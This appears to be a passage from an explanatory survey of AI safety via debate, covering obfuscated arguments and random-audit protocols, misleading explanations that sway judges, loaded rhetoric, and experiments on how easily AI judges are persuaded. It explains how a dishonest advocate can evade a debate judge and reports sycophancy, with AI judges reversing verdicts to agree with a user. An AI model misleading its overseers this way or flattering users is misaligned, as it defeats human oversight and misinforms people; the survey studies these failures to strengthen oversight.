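Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight, over all the sub-claims, that makes this possible:

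ρ = minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where the weights in every set of errors that overturns the conclusion add up to at least 1.

A weight of 1/17 is enough for each of the 66 papers, since overturning the majority takes 17 errors. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9. Each of the 50 papers needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

The rival also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, the wrong sub-claims have a total weight of at least 1, so the rival picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

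The weights needn't be equal. Suppose the conclusion also requires that the list of 99 papers is complete. An error there could overturn the conclusion by itself, so this claim gets a weight of 1 and ρ rises to about 4.9. The rival checks the list's completeness about a fifth of the time and a random paper otherwise. An argument can therefore include a few steps on which the whole conclusion depends, but not many.

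### How many checks it takes

If the prover's answer is false, the rival reaches a false sub-claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each level. Over d levels, the chance of catching the prover is at least

1 / ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so it is nearly useless as a test and the judge has to run many. Li and colleagues show that on the order of ρ^d × log n debates, where n is the length of the question, are enough to make a false answer very unlikely to escape. In the example, 300 debates catch a false answer about 99% of the time.

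A full check would be much longer, because if each claim splits into 99, three levels of splitting produce 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. In 300 debates, the prover has to write and answer about 89,000 sub-claims, and people judge 300 of them. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement, but the prover would have to write out the whole argument.

Random checking saves work only if ρ is much smaller than the number of sub-claims. When an advocate splits a claim into two halves that must both be true, ρ and the number of sub-claims are both 2. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 small claims, and a random check has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a single error, so it saves nothing. Even for robust arguments, the number of debates needed grows quickly with depth. With ρ = 4, ten levels would take about a million debates, though that is still far fewer than the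 99¹⁰ claims at the bottom.

This procedure gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Whatever the other side does, an honest prover with a suitable decomposition always wins, and a rival who follows the instructions catches a false answer with at least the stated probability. Game theorists call such strategies dominant. The guarantees also hold for each question, not only on average.

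But the rival contributes little. It does a calculation about the structure of the argument and then makes a random choice, which a judge with some mathematical help could do without hearing a second expert. When neither expert can find the flaw, random audits and a ban on delicate arguments protect the judge here.

Li and colleagues also prove that this can't be improved much without further assumptions. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker puts m questions to human judges. Then some set of errors would overturn the conclusion but have at most an m/ρ^d chance of affecting any of the answers. The checker therefore needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions to be right at least 90% of the time, whether or not the conclusion is true. In the example that is 52 questions, compared with the 300 that gave 99%.

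The proof treats human judgement as an oracle, so a method that uses some known pattern in people's judgements might do better. Li and colleagues' protocol also doesn't use the fact that the rival can solve the same problems as the prover, and they leave open whether another protocol could.

### How common are obfuscated arguments?

These procedures reject honest arguments as well as dishonest ones, so it matters how often an honest expert can offer only a delicate argument. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs.

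The physics debates are still the main evidence that these arguments arise outside constructed cases. Barnes told AXRP that her team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that dishonest advocates can build them. The team had written several such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. When a reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. So the evidence comes from one subject and from people who knew which answers were false.

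Later experiments haven't settled the matter. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's article, Irving says that these experiments were too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes would like to see a test of whether well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate reach the correct answer very reliably. Judges could easily show a statistically significant gain over some baseline even if debaters regularly produced obfuscated arguments.

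Barnes also lists reasons for hope. She finds it plausible that her recipe fails for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the advocates know. The recipe needs a series of sub-claims about which both experts are really uncertain, and experts who understand a subject well might run out of these quickly. It's also possible that the honest advocates in the physics debates used poor tactics, and could have built sturdier arguments from independent lines of evidence.

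A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many small claims, which is easy with factors of a large number but may be recognisably hard elsewhere. For example, a made-up translation of an unfamiliar language might soon contradict itself. The reply was that weak versions of such arguments are probably common. An AI asked for the best plan it can find may know that more work would turn up a better one without knowing what that plan would be. In most such cases, giving the rival more time would expose the problem. Factoring is different because knowing that a factor exists is so much easier than finding it.

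Another hope is to tell the two kinds of argument apart directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way this might work. The rival multiplies two primes of its own choosing and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The rival chose the primes, so it knows the answer. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, the rival has shown that the prover makes claims about questions it can't answer. But for some problems, such as certain puzzles built from cryptographic codes, nobody can easily produce an example with a known answer. The copy might also notice that the question is a test.

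Barnes doesn't think prover-estimator debate solves the examples from 2020. A judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and these still lose under the new procedures.

### Arguments that are too delicate

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right has a sensitivity of 1,000 if the prover presents them together, and splitting it into stages doesn't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that advocates could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on human judgement. Using Lean would also solve the honest advocate's problem in the factoring example.

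An honest prover also cannot present a conclusion as robust when the evidence splits 50 to 49. Li and colleagues regard this as a natural restriction, since people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements being right. That seems fair as advice about how confident to be, but a court or regulator may still have to decide a close case.

Sometimes the prover can make a delicate claim robust by weakening it. Suppose the $60,000 loss in the fire case is the total of 1,000 invoices for $60 each. The claim that the loss was exactly $60,000 fails if a single invoice is false, so its sensitivity is 1,000. The claim that the loss was at least $45,000 fails only if 251 or more are false, so its sensitivity is about 4. The judge can verify the second claim with a few random checks, but an award of $45,000 would be $15,000 too low.

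More evidence can also help. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. But the judge needs a reason to believe the evidence is independent. A lay judge might count three studies of the same patients as three pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

Some knowledge may have no suitable argument to support it. Barnes mentions an example of Christiano's, in which an AI learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It might know what a sentence means because of patterns across millions of others, and have no short list of reasons that a person could check. On AXRP she described a similar case, in which a model relies on a rule of thumb that worked well throughout its training. The model could in principle defend the rule by reporting how often it had worked, and its rival could dispute the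 figures, but neither would have kept the records.

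## Why does a false argument sometimes win after it has been answered?

An honest advocate can point out the flaw in a false argument and still lose, because winning also requires the judge to prefer the correction to the argument. Suppose a coin lands tails three times and then heads three times. One advocate says that somebody swapped a two-tailed coin for a two-headed one after the third toss. The other correctly replies that it was one fair coin throughout, and that chance sometimes produces runs like this. But a fair coin gives that exact sequence with probability 1/64, while the swap gives it with probability 1. A judge who believes whichever explanation makes the known facts more likely will believe in the swap.

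Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study a judge who reasons this way. The advocates can't hide or invent facts, because everyone already knows them. They compete by offering explanations of the facts instead. Write h for the facts, ω for a possible state of the world, and μ₀(ω) for how likely the judge thought that state was before considering the facts. An explanation m says how probable the facts would be in each state. The judge adopts the explanation with the highest value of

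Pr(h | m) = the sum, over all states ω, of μ₀(ω) × Pr(h | ω, m),

and then draws the conclusions that would follow if that explanation were certainly true.

This rule leaves out how plausible the explanation was beforehand. If people swap coins in this way one time in a thousand, the swap is still only about 6% likely after the six tosses. The rule also doesn't account for the advocate making up the story after seeing the tosses. For each of the 64 possible sequences, an advocate could invent a story that makes it certain, so a perfect fit was available whatever happened.

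The judge also can't come up with explanations without help. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare the judge to a comedy audience, which can tell whether a joke is funny but is worse at writing one.

The false story can be less odd than a coin swap. The working paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), describes an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. All five actually had the same chance of success, and an investor who started with no idea what it was should estimate it at 57%. Somebody who wants the investment says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This story raises the estimate to 80%. The investor accepts it even after hearing the truth, because the record is five times as likely under the false story (8.3%) as under the true one (1.7%).

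### How far a false explanation can go

There is a limit to what an advocate can achieve this way. No explanation can give the facts a probability above 1 in any state, and the winning explanation must fit at least as well as its rival. It follows that

the judge's final belief in ω ≤ μ₀(ω) / Pr(h | the rival explanation).

If the judge will consider any explanation, an advocate facing only that rival can lead the judge to any set of beliefs within this limit.

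Suppose an insurer's expert wants a judge to believe that a shop owner started a fire, which the judge initially thinks is 5% likely. The owner had taken the family photographs home that week. This had nothing to do with the fire, and one owner in five might do it in any given week. The expert can then raise the judge's belief in arson to at most 5% / 20% = 25%. Now suppose the smoke alarm also had a flat battery, which was equally unrelated and also had a probability of one in five. Under the true explanation, the two details together have a probability of only 4%. Since 5% / 4% is more than 100%, there is no longer a limit. The expert can say that arsonists always do both and that nobody else does, and the judge will be certain of arson.

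Facts that are open to interpretation help the dishonest side, even if the judge has read and understood all of them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough such facts, an advocate can lead the judge to any belief that the other facts don't rule out. Facts with only one reading have the opposite effect. For example, if a camera filmed lightning hitting the roof, the photographs and the battery no longer matter.

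In the investor example, a rival who simply tells the truth is a weak safeguard, because an advocate who may use any explanation can still raise the estimate to 99%. A rival who is willing to use a false explanation to lead the investor to the right estimate can limit the advocate to 76%. One such explanation leads to the correct 57% and fits the record 29 times better than the truth does.

In the coin example, such a rival claim might be that the tossing machine would have produced that sequence with any coin. This is false, but it fits the tosses perfectly and leaves the judge with the right opinion of the coin. An honest advocate can't use it, because they have to argue by correct steps.

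### Two opposed advocates can cancel the evidence

Advocates with opposed interests led the judge to the decision a fully informed judge would make when they could prove what they said, but they can lead the judge to ignore the facts when they argue over what known facts mean.

Suppose the judge in the fire case initially expects a loss of $50,000, but the shop's records, properly understood, support an estimate of $60,000. If the judge is leaning towards $60,000, the defendant's accountant can say that a shop like this would have had exactly these records whatever the loss was. That explanation gives the records a probability of 1, so no other explanation can fit them better, and the judge returns to $50,000. If the judge is leaning towards $40,000, the claimant's accountant can say the same thing. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when one advocate wants a higher estimate and another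 a lower one, and the judge is open to every explanation, the judge keeps the original belief in the only equilibrium.

Compared with hearing one advocate, hearing opposed advocates protects the judge when the evidence is weak, but it leads the judge to disregard strong evidence. For the entrepreneur with two failures and three successes, opposed advocates leave the investor at 50%. That is 7 points from the correct estimate, compared with 42 points if one advocate talks the investor up to 99%. If the entrepreneur had succeeded ten times out of ten, the correct estimate would be 92%, but opposed advocates would still leave the investor at 50%.

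Real judges aren't open to every explanation, so competing arguments only partly cancel the effect of the evidence. In a criminal trial, Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect softer evidence, such as a weak alibi, to lose force, but not blood found on the defendant's hands at the scene.

Being more suspicious of biased advocates doesn't solve the problem. A judge who requires their explanations to fit the evidence much better than usual responds less to all evidence and still accepts some misleading explanations.

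A better defence is to make advocates explain the facts before all of them are known. The advocate who blames a coin swap must then predict that the next toss will be heads, and a single tail would refute the story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply a similar test to *Good to Great*, a business book that studied 11 companies because their shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years. The claim that these companies had made a leap fitted the data up to then eight times better than the claim that they had been much the same throughout. With nearly 20 more years of data, the claim of a leap fits 25% worse than the alternative.

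A court could do something similar by asking both accountants how they would interpret the supplier's records before either has seen them. But it has to hold them to their answers. Otherwise, if the records go against one side, that side can make up another excuse to dismiss them.

### An experiment with loaded rhetoric

The judge in this theory considers only how well an explanation fits, but real people also respond to how an advocate presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using AI-written debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent person whom many readers of the original story had suspected. Both sides had to stick to the facts of the story, and each set the scene, argued its case and gave a rebuttal.

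Liu and colleagues then had an AI rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four kinds of loaded rhetoric: anchoring on early information, sheer length, logical fallacies or jargon. Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 rewritten ones (four kinds of rhetoric, two sides, two versions), for a total of 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate without seeing the story, named the culprit, and earned a small bonus if they were right.

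Giving the rhetoric to one side shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving it from one side to the other would shift verdicts by about twice as much.

The experiment can't show which of the four kinds of rhetoric was responsible. Their estimated effects ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but relatively few people saw each kind, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

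The 8.6-point figure may also overstate the effect of ordinary loaded rhetoric. Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge switched to the side with the rhetoric and none switched away, and otherwise had it rewritten again. The participants therefore saw only rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge. But a dishonest advocate with access to AI judges could test arguments in the same way.

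A more important limit for this question is that the experiment left the opponent's speeches unchanged. The opponent had answered the plain version of the argument and had no chance to object that a step was fallacious or that a technical term added nothing. In the lengthened versions, the extra reason went unanswered. So the experiment suggests that answering an argument's substance doesn't cancel the effect of its wording, but it doesn't test whether answering the wording too would.

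Recognizing the rhetoric might help people resist it. After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used rhetoric. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% of the time when it spoke second. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe how speaking first could give such an advantage. If jurors absorb the prosecutor's account before the defence begins, they treat it as part of what they already know, and in some cases no later explanation can change their minds. However, each story in the experiment had a fixed speaking order. The truthful side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it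 went first may just have been easier.

Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This doesn't show that telling people to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

### Judging the experts instead of the arguments

A judge who can't tell which argument is better might still be able to tell which expert is better. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes judging the arguments and judging the experts as the two broad ways to choose between experts who disagree. It calls the first extremely unpromising because experts' training gives them such an advantage over everyone else. The second goes back to Plato, who asked whether an ordinary person could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Its best-known modern treatment is Goldman's *Experts*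 (2001).

Goldman's novice either has no opinions about the experts' subject or doesn't trust those opinions enough to use them. To accept a conclusion because of an argument, the novice would need good reason to believe that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls many of the premises esoteric, meaning that the novice can't check them from personal knowledge.

In the fire case, if the claimant's accountant correctly objects that the stock has been marked down twice for age, the defendant's accountant can falsely reply that the first markdown was for damage. The judge hears two conflicting claims about accounting and can't tell which is true.

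Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- how the two experts perform when they argue with each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- how often they have been right before

Goldman suggests that a novice can learn something about two experts from their argument, even without being able to follow it. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never manages an answer in return, the best explanation may be that the first knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect justification and says it isn't conclusive. He puts much less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since a well-coached witness can also reply that way.

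Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, argues that coaching is a more serious problem than this. A good coach would train an expert to reply confidently to every objection, including ones the expert can't really answer. A novice who can't judge the content can't tell which replies actually answer the objection.

Suppose that without coaching, an expert who is right can answer a damaging objection 95% of the time and an expert who is wrong can answer it 40% of the time. The expert who is wrong is then 12 times as likely to have no answer, so the judge learns a lot when an expert can't answer. If coaching raises the 40% to 95%, both experts are equally likely to have an answer, and the judge learns nothing from whether they do.

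Guerrero also notes that a good performance may show that somebody is an expert, or even the better of the two experts, without showing that they are sincere or that what they are saying now is true. This matters most when experts have something to gain, which Guerrero thinks is often the case. For example, an accountant who knows the books better than anyone may use that knowledge to mislead.

So a side's performance is useful evidence mainly when the judge can recognise an empty answer. In the dispute over the five inspection reports, the insurer's failure to produce a particular day's report was useful evidence because sounding confident could not make up for the missing report. In the dispute over the markdowns, the accountant only has to say something that sounds like accounting, because the judge can't tell whether the answer is empty.

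### What the other kinds of evidence are worth

A novice can often find out about experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing their interests helps a judge choose between two experts only if one has more to gain, and in a damages trial each side usually pays its own accountant.

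Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can predict the next solar eclipse, but everyone can see whether it happens. A novice can test a mechanic in the same way, by noticing whether the car starts. However, jurors can't research the witnesses' records, and for some questions the answer never becomes clear. For example, an accountant who has valued the contents of 50 burned shops may have been wrong every time without anyone finding out.

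Counting the experts on each side seems an obvious way to choose, but Goldman warns that numbers can mislead. Suppose the novice already knows that expert X believes a claim. Learning that expert Y agrees should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

Pr(Y agrees with X, if X is right) / Pr(Y agrees with X, if X is wrong).

If Y agrees with X whatever X says, or agrees 80% of the time whether or not X is right, Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. If Y has checked the claim and would agree 90% of the time when X is right and 30% when X is wrong, Y's agreement triples those odds. So a thousand followers who repeat one leader's opinion add no evidence for it, but one independent check can add a lot.

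In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts, while accepting that it is often a bad idea. Coady argues that the principle behind Goldman's warning isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for that principle depends on an illegitimate assumption.

Followers can provide evidence through their choice of whom to follow. Suppose ten shopkeepers each look into the past work of two accountants, hire one, and from then on repeat whatever that accountant says. Their opinions about a new case add no information about it. But if each shopkeeper has a 70% chance of picking the better accountant, and seven of the ten pick the same one, the odds are about 30 to 1 that this accountant is the better one.

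That calculation assumes that the shopkeepers chose separately. If the first two pick the same accountant, the third may reasonably trust their judgement over a private doubt, and so may everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady uses research on cascades to show what is right in Goldman's principle. When all ten shopkeepers pick the same accountant, the odds that this is the better one are nearly 5,000 to 1 if they chose separately, but only about 5 to 1 if the last eight simply followed the first two.

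The number of experts or followers on each side can still help the judge, but the judge needs to know how they came to agree. Despite the objections, an expert's past success is also useful evidence where the correct answers become known. Neither helps much when both advocates are copies of the same AI system, because they have the same training and the same record. If each copy also gains equally from winning, the judge can't use their interests to choose between them either, and has to go back to evaluating how well they argue.

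### When to ignore an argument

A judge could instead decide not to listen to arguments that are too hard to assess. To see when this makes sense, it helps to split the effect of listening into two parts, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam do in their *Online Appendix*:

When a judge replaces its own explanation with another, the change in its result is the sum of two differences. The first is the result with the true explanation minus the result with the judge's own explanation. The second is the result with the explanation the judge adopts minus the result with the true explanation.

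The first part is what the judge could gain from understanding the facts. The second is the effect of accepting a misleading account of them, which on average can't be above zero.

Suppose a judge would decide correctly 55% of the time alone, 80% with the true explanation, and 70% with the explanations that advocates persuade the judge to accept. The true explanation would add 25 points, and accepting the advocates' explanations instead loses 10 of them, so the judge should listen. If the judge would be right 75% of the time alone, the true explanation would add only 5 points, less than the 10 lost, and the judge should ignore the advocates. A patient who can't interpret a test result is more like the first judge, and an investor who already knows that share prices are mostly unpredictable is more like the second.

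This judge has less to gain from hearing opposed advocates. If their arguments cancel out the evidence completely, the judge ends up no better informed than at the start. A judge who could have learned something from the records alone should then decide from those and skip the arguments. Real arguments probably don't cancel it completely, but even a modest effect of rhetoric can matter. Suppose a plain debate would raise a judge's accuracy from 60% to 65%. If only the dishonest side uses loaded rhetoric, and this lowers accuracy by the 8.6 points that Liu and colleagues found, the judge ends up at about 56%, below the 60% they would have reached alone.

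The judge has to adopt this policy before hearing the arguments, because a good false argument feels convincing. If advocates can find a convincing case for 90% of true answers and 80% of false ones, an undecided judge should be only 53% confident in an answer after hearing a convincing case for it. A judge who can keep to that figure loses nothing by listening, but one who knows they will end up 80% confident has reason not to listen. Adding more judges won't help if the same argument sways them all.

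But ignoring arguments favours whichever side the judge was inclined to believe at the start, and gives that side a reason to make the dispute look hopelessly complicated. It also shuts out correct arguments that could have changed a mistaken opinion. The policy therefore suits judges who have a good starting point, such as reliable figures from similar cases, and who can't tell good arguments in the subject from bad ones.

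A judge might also ignore only part of what the advocates say. In the fire case, the judge could rely on receipts and delivery notes and disregard the dispute over accounting methods. This leaves the advocates much less room to mislead, but it only works if the evidence the judge can assess doesn't unfairly favor one side. Suppose the receipts add up to $75,000, but the stock had lost $15,000 of its value through age, which only an accounting argument can show. A judge who ignores that argument would award $75,000, which is $15,000 too much, even if the claimant's accountant said nothing false.

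## How much does the more capable arguer gain?

A judge has less reason to ignore the two accountants if they are evenly matched. But one side can often afford a better expert, which creates a gap between the advocates. There is also a gap between the advocates and the judge, since even the weaker accountant knows much more accounting than the judge does. The two gaps can change separately. If both sides hire better accountants, the judge falls further behind but the contest stays even. If only the claimant does, the contest also becomes lopsided.

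A simple model, meant only as an illustration, helps to keep the gaps apart. Suppose the judge must choose between two figures for the loss, one true and one false, and that

odds that the true side wins = truth factor × (honest advocate's skill / dishonest advocate's skill).

The truth factor is how much it helps to be right when the advocates are equally skilled. It depends on the question and the judge, and it equals 1 for a judge who can't tell a good argument from a bad one. If it is 3, the odds in favor of the truth are 3 to 1 when the advocates are equally skilled, so the truth wins 75% of the time. If the dishonest advocate is nine times as skilled, the odds are 3 to 9 and the truth wins only 25% of the time. If the honest advocate has that advantage, the odds are 27 to 1 and the truth wins 96% of the time.

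| Stronger advocate's skill compared with the weaker's | Truth wins if the honest advocate is stronger | Truth wins if the dishonest advocate is stronger | Average if a coin toss assigns the sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 times | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 9 times | 96% | 25% | 61% |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 3% | 51% |

Unequal skill lowers average accuracy even when both sides are equally likely to get the better advocate. When the advocates are equally skilled, the honest side wins 75% of the time, so a stronger honest advocate can add at most 25 points, while a stronger dishonest one can take away up to 75. People with good cases may find it easier to hire good advocates, which would help. But with a ninefold skill gap, the better advocate has to be on the honest side about 70% of the time to bring average accuracy back to 75%.

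### Unequal advocates before AI judges

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports an experiment on how much an advocate's skill matters to AI judges. It used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four AI models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments of up to 300 words as advocates for both sides of every case. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different models, then named the party that should win. The experiment had 20 AI judges, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, and about 24,000 trials.

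Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each would have won about half the time if the judge had looked only at the merits of the case. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest (usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o) between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The bottom of the first range is less striking than it looks because, for each pair of advocates, the measure counts whichever one won more often as the stronger. Luck alone therefore pushes it above 50%. With about 100 trials per pair, the measure would come to about 54% even for a judge who ignored the advocates. Even so, Suttle and Lillis found a statistically significant effect for every judge.

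### What a win rate shows without a right answer

Suttle and Lillis chose cases that had divided experienced judges, so they had no answer key to measure accuracy against. But if each case has a right answer, the win rates still set an upper limit on accuracy.

To see why, imagine that two advocates argue every case twice, swapping sides in between. If the same party wins both times, each advocate gets one win. The stronger advocate can only get above 50% by winning some cases from both sides. To reach 71% overall, it has to do this in at least 42% of the cases. In each of those cases the judge has ruled both ways, so one of the two verdicts is wrong. The judge is therefore wrong at least 21% of the time, and

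accuracy ≤ 150% − the stronger advocate's win rate.

If the more capable arguer wins 58% of the time, the judge can be right at most 92% of the time. That ceiling falls to 79% for a win rate of 71%, and to 60% for a win rate of 90%, which isn't much better than a coin toss. The 60% figure is the highest accuracy the most easily swayed judge could have had when the strongest advocate met the weakest.

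A low score doesn't show that a judge is sound, because a judge who tosses a coin also gives each advocate half of the wins. Suttle and Lillis point out this weakness of their measure and ran further tests to find out which judges looked steady for the wrong reason. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score of all when set to minimal reasoning. But it changed its verdict 58% of the time when they swapped the order in which the two parties and their arguments appeared, so it wasn't sticking to a considered view of the case.

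Swapping the order of the arguments changed at least 11% of verdicts for every judge. Some judges consistently favoured whichever side came first, and others whichever came second. For the steadiest judges, random variation may explain the changes. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its verdicts, but it also gave its usual answer only 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. Two runs of a judge like that can disagree up to 15% of the time even when the order stays the same. Random variation can't explain why GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts, since two runs of the same random process disagree at most half of the time.

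In another test, each judge first decided a case without any arguments, then saw one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 7% for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93% for a version of Qwen3-32B. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed 82% of its verdicts. It had seemed hard to persuade when there were two advocates because it couldn't distinguish the better argument from the worse one.

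A second advocate did seem to protect the Claude judges from a different problem, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI models to agree with their users. With two advocates, there is no single user's opinion to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument afresh, but 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

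### What made the stronger advocates stronger

An advocate can win by making a point that the other side missed, or by making the same point more convincingly. The first ought to improve the judge's decision, while the second may not. To separate these effects, Suttle and Lillis sometimes gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had used. If stronger advocates win by finding better points, the summary should reduce their advantage.

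It did so for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant. A more direct test pitted each of two advocates against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the summary. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more from the summary than GPT-5.1. So legal content makes some difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' lead comes from content and how much from presentation.

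A comparison between countries supports the same conclusion. Most of the judges were more sensitive to the advocate's skill in American cases, and AI models probably know more American law than Irish law. Polish alone would not easily explain this difference. But each country contributed only five cases, and the variation between countries was significant in fewer than a third of the comparisons.

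Two law graduates also said which argument in each of 180 pairs was more likely to persuade a judge. Both rated GPT-5.1 the highest, as the AI judges did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive, so the AI judges may have been responding to something that the graduates didn't value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, barely more than the 90 we would expect by chance.

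Making more arguments helped with some judges and hurt with others. The side with more arguments won more often with 15 of the 20 judges, but the difference was significant for only eight. Five of those, including all four versions of Qwen, favoured the side with more arguments. The other three, two versions of Gemini 3 Pro and one of GPT-5.1, favoured the side with fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most arguments as an advocate, about 4.3 per submission, but GPT-5.1 won more often with about 3.8. These counts are rough because an AI model made them. Counting was also hard for people: when two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 submissions, their counts matched for only one submission.

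The kind of argument seemed to matter too. Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn that this may be because advocates appeal to purpose when the wording is against them.

### Lawyers assigned by chance

In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle says that a more persuadable decision-maker gives a greater advantage to people who can pay for the best advocates. This applies to human judges too, but the advantage is hard to measure in ordinary courts, where good lawyers may win more often because they attract clients with strong cases. Two American studies avoided this problem by using courts where lawyers were assigned effectively at random.

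In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied 11,866 serious criminal cases in Las Vegas that the public defender's office assigned by chance to 76 lawyers. Of the defendants, 39% went to prison or jail. Those whose lawyer ranked near the bottom (the 10th percentile) were 14 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those whose lawyer ranked near the top (the 90th). Some of that gap may be luck, since 76 equally good lawyers with 156 cases each would show a gap of about ten points between the same ranks, but statistical tests ruled out all the lawyers being equally good. On average, clients of a lawyer with ten more years in the office received sentences that were 17% shorter. The ranking of the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

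Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder cases in Philadelphia from 1994 to 2005. The court assigned every fifth defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers whom judges appointed. Many defendants later changed lawyers, perhaps because their cases were unusual, so Anderson and Heaton compared the groups by their first assignment. Defendants first assigned to the public defenders were 6.7 percentage points less likely to get a life sentence. But they were only 44 percentage points more likely than the other group to end up with a public defender, so having one reduced the chance of a life sentence by about 6.7 / 0.44, or 15 percentage points.

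After adjusting for differences between the defendants, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders had the following effects:

| Outcome | With appointed lawyers | Change with public defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80% | No significant difference |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 11 points lower |
| Life sentence | 26% | 16 points lower |
| Expected time in prison | 11 years | 2.6 years shorter |

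The estimate for murder convictions is the least certain, because it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The fall in life sentences is more reliable. The odds of a life sentence drop to about a third, while the gap between strong and weak lawyers in Las Vegas changes the odds of being locked up by a factor of just under two.

But these are effects of the whole defence, not just of arguing before a judge. Far fewer than 5% of the Las Vegas cases went to trial, so much of the lawyers' skill must have gone into bargaining with prosecutors. In Philadelphia, the public defenders worked in pairs and had investigators, and 38% of the defendants first assigned to them pleaded guilty, compared with 28% of the others. A better investigator may give the court evidence it would otherwise lack, which is a good reason for the outcome to change. We also do not know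 which outcomes were right, since a better lawyer might save an innocent client or help a guilty one.

### When better debaters help the judge

One well-known experiment seems to contradict this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters argued for three rounds, answering each other's points from earlier rounds, and could quote from the story. A program checked each quotation against the text and marked the genuine ones for the judge. AI judges chose the right answer 48% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges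 went from 60% to 88%.

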